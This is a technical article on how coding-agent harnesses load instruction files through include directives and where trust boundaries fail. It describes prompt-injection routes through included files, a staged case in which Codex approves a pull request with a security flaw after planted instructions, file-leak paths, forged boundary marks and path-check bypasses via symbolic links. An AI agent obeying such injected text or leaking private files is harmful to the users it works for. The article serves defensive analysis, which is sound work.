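# Trust boundaries when AI agents load external files through include directives

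## Instruction files, include directives and whom they make the agent trust

An include directive is a line in a text file that makes an AI agent's software load a second file and pass both to the model. Such lines mostly appear in instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, which hold a software project's standing guidance for the agents that work on its code. A typical instruction file lists the commands that build the project and the rules for writing tests. Instruction files are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub on 16 October 2026 and found a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the top level of 26.3% of them, and of 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars.

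A user can read an instruction file and judge it. But if that file includes others, people the user doesn't know may have written part of what the model reads, and their text can have the same authority as the user's own requests.

### The model, the harness and the context

A coding agent consists of a language model and an agent harness, the software around the model that gathers its input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, describe the two as working in a loop. The harness sends text to the model, the model replies with (say) a request to run the project's tests, and the harness runs them and sends back the result. All the text the model receives for its next step is its context. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, a study of twelve harnesses, write the loop as

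Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ exec(Tᵢ; E)

where Cᵢ is the context at round i, Tᵢ is the set of tool calls that the model chose after reading it, and E is the environment in which the harness carries them out. Nothing leaves the context in this simple version. An instruction file that the harness loads at launch is therefore in front of the model at every later step, and so is whatever the file includes. Real harnesses do condense long sessions, but according to Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, that harness then reads the project's top-level CLAUDE.md from disk again and puts it back.

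The harness sends the context as a series of messages, each with a message role, a label that indicates how much authority the text has. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. Tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own, and the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. After OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, the blogger thezvi compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged, though the list of risks now has a separate entry for manipulation by third parties. Anthropic's programming interface has fewer roles, but Li and colleagues report that in its documentation Anthropic also puts system instructions above conflicting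 user ones and tells developers to keep untrusted content in tool results.

The application, not the model, sets a message's role, so harness developers decide how much authority a project's files get. Li and colleagues found that Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Claude Code put project instruction files in the user role, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code put them in the higher system role. Anthropic's documentation, which covers versions up to 2.1.309 (autumn 2026), confirms that Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message after the system prompt.

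That choice makes some sense, because OpenAI intends the user role for what end users type but also allows it as "a catch-all" for other material the model should see. But under the same document, any unquoted instruction in a user message has the user's authority, so a sentence that a stranger wrote in a project file has the same authority as a request the user typed.

### No hard line between instructions and data

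Developers train models to respect role labels, but no mechanism enforces them. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this to old telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle a command into the handset. The weakness lasted until AT&T redesigned its switches and moved the signals to a separate channel, but a language model has only one channel for both instructions and data.

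In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection can't be fixed the way SQL injection can. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, for example, a web form, and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command. A model has no equivalent fix, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, or mark the data as data, but the model still has no built-in distinction between the two.

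Prompt injection exploits this gap. A third party places text in an agent's input to make the agent act against its user's wishes. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. A check should catch such text at the trust boundary, the point where content from a less trusted party enters a more trusted place. David C cites a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, the model's privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an agent that has loaded five people's files would have the privileges of the least trusted of the five.

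### Three routes into the context

The harness may load a file because of its name and location, without anyone mentioning it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md files in the directory where the user starts it and in every directory above, and loads those in subdirectories when the agent reads or edits a file there. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes similar searches in Mistral Vibe and OpenCode.

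The second route is an include directive. In Claude Code, it is an @ sign followed by a path, as in @docs/style.md, and can appear anywhere in the file outside code formatting. The harness loads the named file alongside the one that named it, without the model choosing whether to load it. Li and colleagues found the same kind of syntax in Qwen Code, Gemini CLI and Goose, and in all four tools an included file can include others. The starting instruction file and all the files it includes, directly or through other files, form an include tree.

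The model may instead open the file itself with a tool, because the task seems to require it. The contents come back as a tool result, which has no authority under OpenAI's ranking.

The same file can have quite different authority depending on how it is loaded, and the difference may be one character. A CLAUDE.md that consists of "@AGENTS.md" always loads that file. Anthropic warns that if CLAUDE.md instead contains a plain-language request to read AGENTS.md, the model sees the file only if it decides to open it. One of the practitioners' articles that dos Santos and colleagues reviewed says Claude will often ignore a path that an instruction file merely mentions. A plain-language request still carries risk, because an instruction file that tells the model to read another document and obey it delegates authority to that document, and a model that follows OpenAI's rules has reason to comply.

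### Why people use includes

Projects use include directives in instruction files mostly to avoid keeping two copies of the same rules. Many agents read AGENTS.md, while Claude Code long read only CLAUDE.md, so projects kept their rules in AGENTS.md and put a one-line include in CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki counted 872 repositories with exactly this include, more than a third of the 2,388 that have both files. Fewer projects have needed the include since 18 September 2026, when Claude Code 2.1.277 began to read AGENTS.md automatically in projects without a CLAUDE.md. Projects with both files still use it.

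Developers may also want includes for personal preferences that don't concern the rest of the team. Anthropic suggests a private CLAUDE.local.md that stays out of version control, but that file exists only in the working copy where the developer created it. An include that points to the developer's home directory works in every working copy. Similarly, several projects can include the same set of team review rules. Includes do not make the context smaller, since every included file loads in full with its parent.

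### Who writes the text

As one would expect, the user and the project's maintainers write the agent's instructions. An outside contributor also does so when their pull request (a proposed change to the code) changes an instruction file or anything it includes. If the maintainers use an agent to review the pull request, the agent may load the contributor's version before any human has accepted it.

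The publisher of a dependency, a package of outside code that the project relies on, can also add instructions for the agent. Zarzycki found 93 projects whose instruction files contain a block written by a framework or tool. Next.js, a framework for building websites, wrote the block in 44 of them. Its development server adds the block to AGENTS.md when it detects a coding agent, and adds it again if someone deletes it, as the Next.js team documents (October 2026). The block directs the model to guides inside the installed package, which change with each upgrade. For version 16.2, the Next.js team also recommended a CLAUDE.md that includes AGENTS.md, so that Claude Code would receive the block too. Next.js does this openly and for a sensible reason, since models often know only older versions of the framework, but it also means that the publisher's text reaches the model under the maintainers'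 name.

According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenCode can load instruction files from web addresses. Whoever controls such an address can change the instructions without touching the project.

Agents also write some of this text. Of the instruction sets whose history Zarzycki could trace, 41.7% had at least one change with a coding agent's signature, although the signature does not show which sentences the agent wrote.

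A small invented project involves several of these people. Its CLAUDE.md has two includes, and one of the included files has its own include. ~ stands for the user's home directory.

| File | How it enters the context | Author |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | the harness finds it by name | the project's maintainers |
| docs/style.md | CLAUDE.md includes it | an outside contributor, whose pull request the maintainers merged |
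| ~/team/review.md | CLAUDE.md includes it | the user, who keeps a team's review checklist there |
| vendor/charts/NOTES.md | docs/style.md includes it | the publisher of a charts library that the maintainers copied into the project |

If the user starts the agent in the project's top directory, only ~/team/review.md lies outside it. The line that loads this file is therefore an external include, and Claude Code asks permission for those. It is also the only one of the four files that the user wrote. The notes from the charts publisher, whom the user has never dealt with, are inside the project and look like part of it.

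### Hostile text coming in, private files going out

The obvious danger in this tree is that the charts publisher, or someone who has broken into the publisher's account, adds a sentence to NOTES.md telling agents to skip the security tests. The user's agent would read it at the next launch. Li and colleagues had Codex review a pull request with a serious security flaw. Codex reported the flaw when the pull request contained only the code, but found nothing wrong and approved the change when the pull request also added an instruction file with a few such sentences. This was a single staged case, and Codex loaded the file because of its name rather than through an include, but an included file would put the same kind of text in the agent's context.

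Include directives can also expose the user's private files. Suppose the contributor's docs/style.md contained a line that included a private file from the user's home directory. A harness that followed the line would copy the file into the context, and the next request would send its contents to the company that runs the model. The contributor would see them only if the agent also wrote them somewhere public, such as in a comment on a pull request. The included file is harmless in this case, and the risk comes from whoever wrote the include line. With hostile text, the risk comes from the author of the included file, and the maintainers may have written the include in good faith. A check on only one of these authors would miss one of the two dangers.

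There is much less published evidence on leaks. Li and colleagues treat includes only as a way of bringing text in. Anthropic says Claude Code's permission dialog is meant to protect against files that other people commit to a shared project, which could refer to either danger.

### What older include features teach

Both dangers are older than language models. PHP, a programming language for web servers, has an include statement that loads another file and runs it. Some programs built the file's name from whatever a visitor sent, so attackers sent the web address of their own code and the server ran it (remote file inclusion). XML, a format for structured documents, has external entities, which are names that the parsing software replaces with the contents of a file or web address. Attackers used them to make servers copy private files into their replies. In response, PHP's developers turned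 off includes from web addresses by default, and programmers set their XML parsers to refuse external entities. Limits on which paths a harness will follow take the same approach, and they should work about as well against leaks, which are still an ordinary file access problem. Hostile text is harder to stop, because a harness has no equivalent of the PHP function that prints a file without running it. The model reads everything in its context, and ordinary English can redirect it. David C therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises designers to focus on limiting what a misled system can do.

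## How an include directive becomes text in the model's context

Harnesses that support include directives resolve them in much the same way, with ordinary code and before the model sees anything. The harness searches the instruction file for directives, loads the files they name, searches those files too, and puts the text together:

```
LOAD(file, depth, seen):
    text = contents of file
    for each directive in text, outside code spans and code blocks:
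        target = the directive's path, resolved from file's own directory
        if depth = maximum, or target is in seen,
           or target is not allowed, missing or too large:
            skip this directive
        otherwise:
            add target to seen
            replace the directive with
                start mark + LOAD(target, depth + 1, seen) + end mark
    return text
```

The first call is LOAD(CLAUDE.md, 0, {CLAUDE.md}). The record called "seen" stops two files that include each other from loading forever.

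Anthropic documents Claude Code's include rules in prose. Google documents Gemini CLI's rules in *Memory Import Processor* and also publishes the agent's code. Most of the Gemini CLI details below come from a 2025 change to that code, Hutchison's *fix: CLAUDE.md compatibility for GEMINI.md*, and later versions may differ. The third implementation is version 0.1.0 of caliban, a small open-source agent written in Rust, whose developer modelled its includes on Claude Code's.

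### Finding the directives

In Claude Code, an include directive can appear in the middle of a sentence. One of Anthropic's examples, "See @README for project overview", loads the whole README. An author who wants to mention a path without loading the file has to put the path in backticks. Each space in a path needs a backslash before it, and Claude Code ignores a path in quotation marks.

In Hutchison's version of the Gemini CLI code, a directive is an @ at the start of the text or after a space, followed by a letter, a dot or a slash. Everything up to the next space is the path. The @ in an email address therefore does nothing, but a colleague's handle like @alice counts as a path, and the model receives an error comment because no such file exists. A comma right after a path is read as part of it and breaks the include. The CLI ignores directives in code regions but follows those in HTML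 comments, which GitHub hides when it displays the formatted page. Reviewers should therefore read the raw text of an instruction file.

caliban accepts directives only at the start of a line, where they're easier to spot. But it replaces the whole line, so any words after the path disappear, and it doesn't skip code blocks. If an instruction file showed a Python example with the line @pytest.fixture, caliban would look for a file of that name and put an error note in place of the line. So the same instruction file can have a different include tree in each agent that reads it.

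### From a path to a file

All three tools resolve a relative path from the directory of the file that contains it, not from the directory where the user started the agent. In the invented charts project, docs/style.md includes the chart publisher's notes, so the line must be @../vendor/charts/NOTES.md. Without the ../, the harness would look for a folder called docs/vendor, which doesn't exist. The harness then checks whether it may load the file and, if so, reads it. Tools differ a lot in which locations they permit.

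The record of loaded files can cover the whole load or only one branch of the include tree. caliban keeps a list of the files it is currently loading, to catch loops, and a set of those it has already loaded. If a second directive names the same file, caliban inserts a one-line note instead of the text. Gemini CLI's default mode copies the record for each branch, so if two files both include the same set of rules, the rules appear twice in the model's context. Hutchison's version also leaves the starting file out of the record, so if an included file includes the starting file, the starting file's text appears a second time before the loop stops.

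### The four files in order

Suppose CLAUDE.md contains a line about running the tests, its two directives, and a rule against committing to the main branch. The contributor's docs/style.md has a rule about indentation, the directive for the charts notes, and a rule about names. The other two files have one line each. The pseudocode produces the text on the left in this order:

```
Run the tests with "make test".              CLAUDE.md
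Indent with two spaces.                      docs/style.md
Use version 3 of the chart functions.        vendor/charts/NOTES.md
Write variable names in full.                docs/style.md
Flag every function without a test.          ~/team/review.md
Never commit to the main branch.             CLAUDE.md
```

The publisher's sentence ends up between two of the contributor's rules, and the maintainers' last rule comes after everyone else's text.

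caliban would give this order, provided the user approved the file in the home directory. Gemini CLI would do the same with a GEMINI.md as the starting file, except that its code doesn't recognise a path that begins with ~. The line @~/team/review.md would stay in the text as written, and the only file that the user wrote would be missing.

In the settings, users can also switch Gemini CLI to a flat mode, which puts each included file after its parent instead of inside it and leaves the directives in place. This mode processes each file's directives from last to first. If the checklist were inside the project, the model's context would contain CLAUDE.md, the checklist, docs/style.md and the charts notes, in that order.

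It's less clear what Claude Code does with a directive in the middle of a file. Anthropic says that if a CLAUDE.md begins with an include of AGENTS.md, Claude reads AGENTS.md first and then the rest. But Gemini CLI's documentation describes Claude Code's result as a flat sequence of files. Claude Code also puts all the instruction files it finds at launch in sequence, starting with the organisation's file, then the user's, then the project's from the top directory down. No file formally overrides another, and Anthropic warns that if two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

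### Where one file ends and the next begins

By default, Gemini CLI puts an HTML comment with the path before and after each included file's text. In flat mode, it uses a plain line with the path instead. According to Gemini CLI's documentation, Claude Code also marks the boundaries and gives the path names.

caliban writes HTML comments too, but it loses some of them. Before it inserts an included file, it strips the HTML comments from that file's finished text to save space. By then the text already contains the comments that mark the file's own includes. In the charts project, the publisher's sentence would therefore lose its marks and look to the model like part of docs/style.md. Another open-source loader, aster's *load_hints.rs*, marks included files at every level but puts only a line break between the starting files that it finds in different directories.

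If a harness joins files without labeling them, the model's context doesn't show which file a sentence came from. A closing remark such as "this applies only to the test folder" may seem to cover the next file as well, and if one file leaves a code block unclosed, the text that follows becomes part of the block. A user's instruction to be wary of anything under vendor/ has no effect, because that path no longer appears in the context.

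Marks help, but they are text like everything else in the context, so an included file could contain a copy of the closing mark, and whatever followed it would look like the parent's text. Gemini CLI's code inserts included text without checking for such copies. caliban strips comments, which would remove a false mark but also the real nested ones. Claude Code has a neater fix for the output of hooks, which are commands that it runs at set moments. Anthropic explains that if the output contains the tag that the harness puts around its own reminders, Claude Code replaces the tag's opening bracket so that it no longer works as a tag. The same fix would suit include marks. However, even a reliable mark would only show the included file's path, not who wrote the text.

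### A depth limit does not limit volume

A maximum depth stops long chains of includes, but it does little about wide trees. If every file includes b others and the harness follows d hops, the number of files is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

Claude Code's documentation from autumn 2026 gives a limit of four hops. If each file includes five others, that limit allows 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 files, counting the first. Anthropic's *Manage Claude's memory* gave a limit of five hops in July 2025, which would allow 3,906 files.

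Where the record covers only one branch, the 781 texts don't even need 781 files. Suppose each of the four levels has five files, and every file includes all five on the next level. Gemini CLI's default mode would insert 781 texts from just 21 files, whereas caliban would insert each file once. Volume therefore depends on the size limits:

| Tool and date | Maximum depth | Limit per file | Limit on the total |
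|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, autumn 2026 | 4 hops | 4 MiB at launch; 40,000 to 200,000 characters for files in subdirectories | a warning only |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 code | 5 by default (previously 10); flat mode has no limit | none in the import code | none in the import code |
| caliban 0.1.0, 2026 | 5 | 64 KB | 256 KB |

English text has about four characters per token, so a single 4 MiB file would roughly fill a million-token context. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, and Claude Code warns about longer files but still loads them. The limit for subdirectory files depends on the model. It is 40,000 characters with a 200,000-token context, and 150,000 or 200,000 characters with a million-token context. The limit applies to each included file separately. Claude Code began applying it to files that load on demand in version 2.1.309.

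Of the three, only caliban sets a fixed limit on the total size of included text. Its 256 KB budget fits four files of the maximum size, and it replaces each directive that would exceed the budget with a note. The budget also limits how much text a stranger's file can add, however many directives it contains.

### When files load, and how to see which ones did

Claude Code loads an included file when it loads the file containing the include directive. This happens at launch or, if the containing file is in a subdirectory, when Claude first works with a file in that subdirectory. According to Anthropic, viewing a single file there with a shell command such as cat is enough to trigger loading. New instructions can therefore enter the context hours into a session, long after the user last checked.

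When the context is nearly full, Claude Code compacts the session, replacing the conversation with a summary. Anthropic says that CLAUDE.md files from subdirectories are summarised too, because they are part of the conversation, unlike the top-level CLAUDE.md. A subdirectory's file loads again when Claude next works there. Until then, the summary may keep the gist of an instruction but not the path of the file it came from.

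caliban has a simpler rule. Under the design that Ford (2026), in *ADR 0036 · CLAUDE.md ancestor walk + @-imports*, sets out, a subdirectory's file stays in the system prompt for the rest of the session. The harness neither removes it when the agent moves on nor reloads it if someone edits it. Ford accepts that the prompt can only grow, on the grounds that this matches how users think about it.

In Claude Code, the command /context lists the files that loaded at launch. It leaves out subdirectory files, but the terminal shows a line with the path when one of them loads. For a lasting record, users can set up a hook on the InstructionsLoaded event, which occurs whenever a CLAUDE.md or rules file loads. Anthropic has Claude Code pass the hook the file's path, the reason it loaded and, for an include, the path of the parent. In the charts project the log would contain these entries, though with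 absolute paths:

| File | Reason | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | session_start | |
| docs/style.md | include | CLAUDE.md |
| vendor/charts/NOTES.md | include | docs/style.md |
| ~/team/review.md | include | CLAUDE.md |

That is enough to rebuild the include tree. There are separate reasons for files that load because of a subdirectory, a rule tied to certain files, or compaction.

However, the hook can't block anything. It also runs when a CLAUDE.md includes AGENTS.md, but not when Claude Code reads AGENTS.md directly. If a project deletes a CLAUDE.md that contained only that include, Claude Code still reads AGENTS.md, but the hook no longer logs it.

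Gemini CLI's import code returns a tree that lists each file under the one that imported it. The documentation recommends using this tree for debugging, but in flat mode it contains only the starting point.

### Directives and written requests

OpenCode treats an @ path in AGENTS.md as ordinary text. OpenCode's *Rules* gives two alternatives and recommends listing the files in the "instructions" field of opencode.json. The harness always loads the listed files, so the field works as an include directive. It also accepts patterns, so a single entry such as packages/*/AGENTS.md loads a file from every package in the project.

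Alternatively, the author can write an instruction in AGENTS.md for the model to open @ references with its Read tool when a task needs them. OpenCode's sample wording also instructs the model to treat the contents as "mandatory instructions that override defaults" and to follow further references in those files. The files arrive as tool results, so the import code's depth counter and record of loaded files don't apply, and the depth of the chain depends on which references the model opens.

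The same line can be a request to the model in one harness and a directive to the harness itself in another. Claude Code expands @ paths in any AGENTS.md that it reads directly. OpenCode's sample file contains a request that the model not load every reference in advance, but if someone opened that project in Claude Code, it would load the referenced files at launch, before the model read the request.

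A limit on imports can also unintentionally leave a directive for the model to act on. When Gemini CLI reaches its maximum depth, it leaves the remaining directives in the text, and aster does the same with a path that it refuses to load. The model then sees a reference to a file and may open it with a tool. Keeping a file out of the context therefore requires the same restriction on both the import code and the tool that reads files. Claude Code deliberately leaves some of the reading to the model when a subdirectory file is too long, giving Claude the start of the file and a note to read the rest.

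The two routes can also deliver different text. Anthropic says that Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md before the model sees it, so maintainers can leave notes for each other there. The comments are visible if Claude opens the file with its Read tool. Text from a tool read is also less likely to stay in context. After compaction, Claude Code rereads at most five of the files Claude has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified, and Anthropic says that it restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. A style guide that the model opened early in a long session may well be gone by the end, while one that the top-level CLAUDE.md includes should load again with it.

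## Which files, folders and web addresses may be included

Coding agents differ widely in what an include directive can load. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, accepts only files from the repository, while OpenCode also accepts web addresses. The table gives the documented rules for six tools as of late 2026. The rules for Claude Code come from Anthropic, those for Copilot CLI from GitHub, and those for Gemini CLI from its documentation and Hutchison's 2025 code. The rest come from OpenCode's *Instructions*, the documentation of the open-source agent goose, and the *Steering* documentation of Amazon's agent Kiro. A tool may still accept a type of path marked "not documented".

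| Tool and date of source | Syntax | File types | Absolute and home paths | Paths outside the project | Web addresses | Nested inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, up to 2.1.309, autumn 2026 | @path | no limit documented | both | yes, but project files need the user's approval | not documented | yes, 4 hops |
| Gemini CLI, undated page and 2025 code | @path | any; only .md before the 2025 change | absolute paths inside the project; no ~ paths | no | no | yes, 5 levels by default |
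| Copilot CLI, undated | @ and a relative path | no limit documented | neither | no, except inside the user's instructions directory | not documented | yes |
| OpenCode, undated | "instructions" list in the configuration | no limit documented | both | yes | yes | no |
| goose, undated | @path | no limit documented | not documented | not documented | not documented | yes, according to Li and colleagues |
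| Kiro, 21 October 2026 | # and then file:path in double square brackets | no limit documented | not documented | depends on the session's read permissions | not documented | not documented |

Google has since withdrawn Gemini CLI from free users and individual subscribers. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) gives the date as 18 June 2026 and names Antigravity CLI as the successor. Companies with a Standard or Enterprise licence and users with paid API keys keep access. Notes for the university course INFS4205/7205 describe @ references in Antigravity's rule files too. Gemini CLI's import code matters beyond its own users because other agents have the same functions.

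### Where each tool draws the line

GitHub requires include paths in Copilot CLI to be relative and to stay inside the repository or, for a user's local instructions, inside the directory that holds them. Paths that begin with / or ~/ don't load. This prevents a contributor from including a file in the user's home directory simply by naming it, but it also blocks a legitimate use. Copilot CLI reads CLAUDE.md too, so in the invented charts project it would load docs/style.md but not ~/team/review.md, the user's own checklist.

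Claude Code treats an included file as external if it is outside the directory where the user starts the session. Suppose the charts repository has a folder packages/web whose CLAUDE.md includes ../../docs/style.md. If the user starts Claude Code in packages/web, the style guide is external and needs approval, even though it is in the same repository.

Starting Claude Code in the home directory is more dangerous, because no file in that directory then counts as external under Anthropic's definition. A directive in a downloaded project could name a private file elsewhere in the home directory, and the approval dialog presumably would not appear. Users can avoid this by starting the agent in the project's folder.

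Gemini CLI sets the boundary automatically. Hutchison's code searches upward from the instruction file for a .git directory and permits includes from anywhere below the directory that contains it. If it finds none, it permits includes only from the instruction file's own directory. The boundary is usually the repository, but some developers keep their whole home directory in Git to back up their settings. If one of them unzips a project there that has no .git directory of its own, the search continues up to the home directory, and the project's GEMINI.md can include anything in it.

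The tools also differ in how they handle includes in the user's global instructions. Claude Code loads the includes in ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md without asking, wherever they point, because the user wrote that file. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday desktop work, skips any that point outside the session's working directory. Gemini CLI's 2025 code has no exception for global files, so a GEMINI.md in ~/.gemini can normally include only files from that folder.

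Kiro resolves relative paths in a project's steering files (its own kind of instruction file) from the top of the workspace, but it resolves those in AGENTS.md from the folder that contains that file. If a maintainer moves a reference from one to the other, it may point to a different file or to none. When Kiro can't resolve a reference, it leaves a visible marker in the text.

### Codex, Cursor and Qwen Code

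Codex has no documented include directive, so a line such as @docs/style.md should reach the model as plain text. The model would then see the rules in that file only if it opened the file. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex finds instruction files by name, taking at most one per directory from the project's top directory down to the working directory. Users can add other file names in their own configuration. Codex stops adding files when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, a limit users can change.

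Cursor's documentation and user reports conflict on whether Cursor includes files referenced with @. In the forum thread *Does @file syntax works in .mdc rules?*, a user quotes the documentation as saying that @ followed by a file name includes the file in a rule, but someone replies that the feature doesn't work yet. Another user reports in *Automatically follow file paths preceded by @ in AGENTS.md* that neither the editor nor the command-line version follows such paths. Cursor advises authors to keep rules short by referencing files instead of copying their contents. A team that relies on these references should test them in its own version, for instance by asking the agent for a harmless fact that appears only in the referenced file.

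Qwen Code closely resembles Gemini CLI. According to Qwen's documentation, @ paths can appear anywhere in QWEN.md and are resolved from that file's location. Another Qwen page also documents absolute paths, nested includes and a check called validateImportPath. Gemini CLI has a check with the same name, and IBM documents one for AGENTS.md files in its agent Bob. If these are copies of the same code, a flaw in the original may persist in each copy until that copy's developers fix it.

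An ordinary Markdown link is weaker than an include directive because, according to VS Code's documentation, a link in an instruction file doesn't guarantee that the linked text reaches the model. According to the same documentation, the harness determines which instruction files load, so choosing a Claude model in a Copilot session doesn't load Claude Code's rules.

### Web addresses

Only one of the six tools, OpenCode, has documented support for web addresses. It fetches each address in the "instructions" list when its configuration loads, with a five-second timeout. If a fetch fails, OpenCode skips the address or keeps the text it fetched last. It adds the text to the initial instructions, after the AGENTS.md files. Li and colleagues found that OpenCode puts project instructions in the system role, so text from a web page may well have more authority than the user's request.

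OpenCode's documentation does not describe a step where the user approves a web address. OpenCode also combines the entries from every configuration file, so an address in a project's configuration is added to those the user chose. Limits on the agent's web tool may not block requests to these addresses, because the harness fetches them without the model calling a tool.

A web address has weaknesses that a local file doesn't. OpenCode accepts unencrypted http:// addresses, so anyone who controls the network between the agent and the server can replace the text. A server can also send the agent a different page from the one a reviewer sees in a browser. Even if the page is harmless, its owner can see when people start their agents and from which network.

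Most teams that want central rules could commit a copy of the page to the project instead of loading it from a web address. They would have to update the copy by hand, but every change would go through review. If a team needs a live address, the harness should ask the user to approve the full address and accept only encrypted connections. The page's content can still change after the user approves it.

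### Folders and patterns

A pattern in OpenCode's list, such as docs/guidelines/*.md, also covers files that don't exist yet. A contributor who adds a matching file gives the agent new instructions without touching the configuration, although a running session may not pick them up until the configuration next changes. Claude Code similarly loads every .md file in .claude/rules/ and its subfolders, either at launch or when Claude works with matching files. Reviewers should treat a new file in either folder like a change to CLAUDE.md.

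Kiro lets authors include less than a whole file. A folder reference inserts only a list of what the folder contains, one level deep. This keeps the files' contents out of the context but not their names, which a contributor can choose. Authors can also include a range such as lines 12 to 28. This keeps the included text short, but if someone adds a paragraph at the top of the file, the same range covers different text.

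Claude Code separates permission to read a folder from permission to take instructions from it. The option --add-dir gives Claude access to a second directory, but the harness ignores the CLAUDE.md files there unless the user also sets an environment variable. That seems a sensible default, because a developer may want the agent to look something up in an old project without following that project's rules. Copilot CLI has a separate setting for additional instruction directories, which users have to list themselves.

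A project's settings file can also set the folder where Claude Code stores the notes that Claude writes for itself. Claude Code loads the beginning of the notes' index, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, at the start of each session. Anthropic applies the same workspace trust rule to this setting as to hooks, presumably because whoever chooses the folder may also control its contents.

### Limits on file types protect little

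Before Hutchison's change in 2025, Gemini CLI included only files with a .md extension. For any other file, it logged a warning and replaced the directive with an error comment. Hutchison removed the restriction to make GEMINI.md files behave more like CLAUDE.md files, so a directive can now load JSON or source code.

The old rule offered almost no protection against hostile text. It would have allowed the charts publisher's NOTES.md, since Markdown is the usual format for instructions in ordinary English. A model can also read instructions in a Python comment or in the description field of package.json, and goose's own examples include package.json in the hints file. Even a rule that permitted only data formats would let in any text that fits inside a quoted string.

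The rule did somewhat more to prevent leaks, because developers usually keep passwords and access keys in files with names like .env or credentials.json. But it checked only the name in the directive, so the harness would have accepted a link called notes.md that led to a credentials file. Restricting file types may be worthwhile to keep images and huge data files out of the context, but it doesn't show who wrote a file or whether its contents are private.

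### Why comparing path strings fails

A harness that limits includes to one directory has to decide whether a given file is inside it. This can be difficult because the same file can have many paths, and the paths of unrelated folders can begin with the same letters.

Suppose the charts project is in /home/ana/charts, next to two private folders called private and charts-private. The harness joins the path in the directive to the project's path and checks the result in one of four ways. It can compare the text as written, or first remove each ../ along with the folder before it. It can also require a complete folder name, so that "charts" doesn't match "charts-private". Or it can get the real path from the operating system, with all symbolic links resolved, and compare that. The table shows which includes would load under each check.

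| Path in the directive | Location of the file | Text as written | ../ removed | Complete folder names | Real path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| docs/style.md | the project | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ../private/notes.md | private | yes | no | no | no |
| ../charts-private/notes.md | charts-private | yes | yes | no | no |
| docs/notes.md, a symbolic link | private | yes | yes | yes | no |
| docs/log.md, a hard link | the project and private | yes | yes | yes | yes |

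Gemini CLI had the error in the third row. It checked only whether the resolved path began with the permitted directory's path as text, so a neighbouring folder whose longer name started with the same characters also passed. In Hutchison's version, the path must equal the permitted directory or begin with that directory followed by a separator, the slash or backslash between folder names. This fully fixes that error. But the title of the change mentions only compatibility with CLAUDE.md, so a developer who maintains a copy of the code could easily miss that it also closed a security gap.

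The same change also let a file include others from anywhere in the project. Previously, it could include only files from its own directory or below, so docs/style.md couldn't have loaded the publisher's notes from vendor/charts. The older limit was inconvenient, but it made it harder for a file in one part of a project to bring in text from another.

Hutchison's change adds no step that resolves links, so the fourth row remains a problem in that version. A sound check resolves both sides before comparing them:

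```
INSIDE(directory, path):
    d = real path of directory
    p = real path of path
    return p = d or p begins with d + separator
```

The harness has to resolve links in the permitted directory's path as well as in the file's. On a Mac, for example, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp. If the harness resolved only the included file's path, it would refuse every include in a project under /tmp. The harness should also read the file through the path it checked. Removing ../ by editing the path as text can lead to a different file from the one the operating system would open, because the system follows a link before it moves up to the parent folder. A harness that checks the edited path but opens the original may therefore read a file it never checked.

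### Links, network paths and files that change places

A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file or folder, and programs that open the link normally open that file or folder instead. Git stores symbolic links, so an outside contributor can add one in a pull request, where it looks like a one-line file containing a path.

Claude Code treats a symbolic link in .claude/rules/ like an external include if the link points outside the working directory. Anthropic says the linked rules load only after the user approves external includes for the project, and that the approval dialog lists them alongside the @ paths. After approval, Claude Code loads only the linked rules that apply to all files, not those tied to particular paths. It also detects circular links.

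Links complicate exclusions as well, because a linked file has two paths: the link's and the target's. Claude Code users can exclude instruction files with the claudeMdExcludes setting. Before version 2.1.239, a pattern for a linked rules file worked only if it matched the target's path. A pattern can now match either path, which is safer because a user may know only one of them.

A hard link is a second name for a file. It has no target for the harness to resolve, so the real-path check passes. Git doesn't store hard links, so a contributor can't add one in a pull request, but a program on the user's computer can create one, and some archive formats can contain them.

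If a harness refused every file with more than one name, it would also block legitimate includes from packages installed with pnpm, a package manager that uses hard links to save disk space. Anthropic applies a narrower rule in desktop Cowork sessions, where Claude Code skips the user's global CLAUDE.md if that file is itself a symbolic or hard link.

A harness needs to check for network paths before it resolves them. A path such as \\server\share on Windows, or one under /net on some Unix systems, can lead to another computer, and looking it up can contact that computer. On Windows, the lookup may also send the server a hashed form of the user's password. If a path is a link, the harness can read the link's stored target without following it, and reject the link if the target is on a network.

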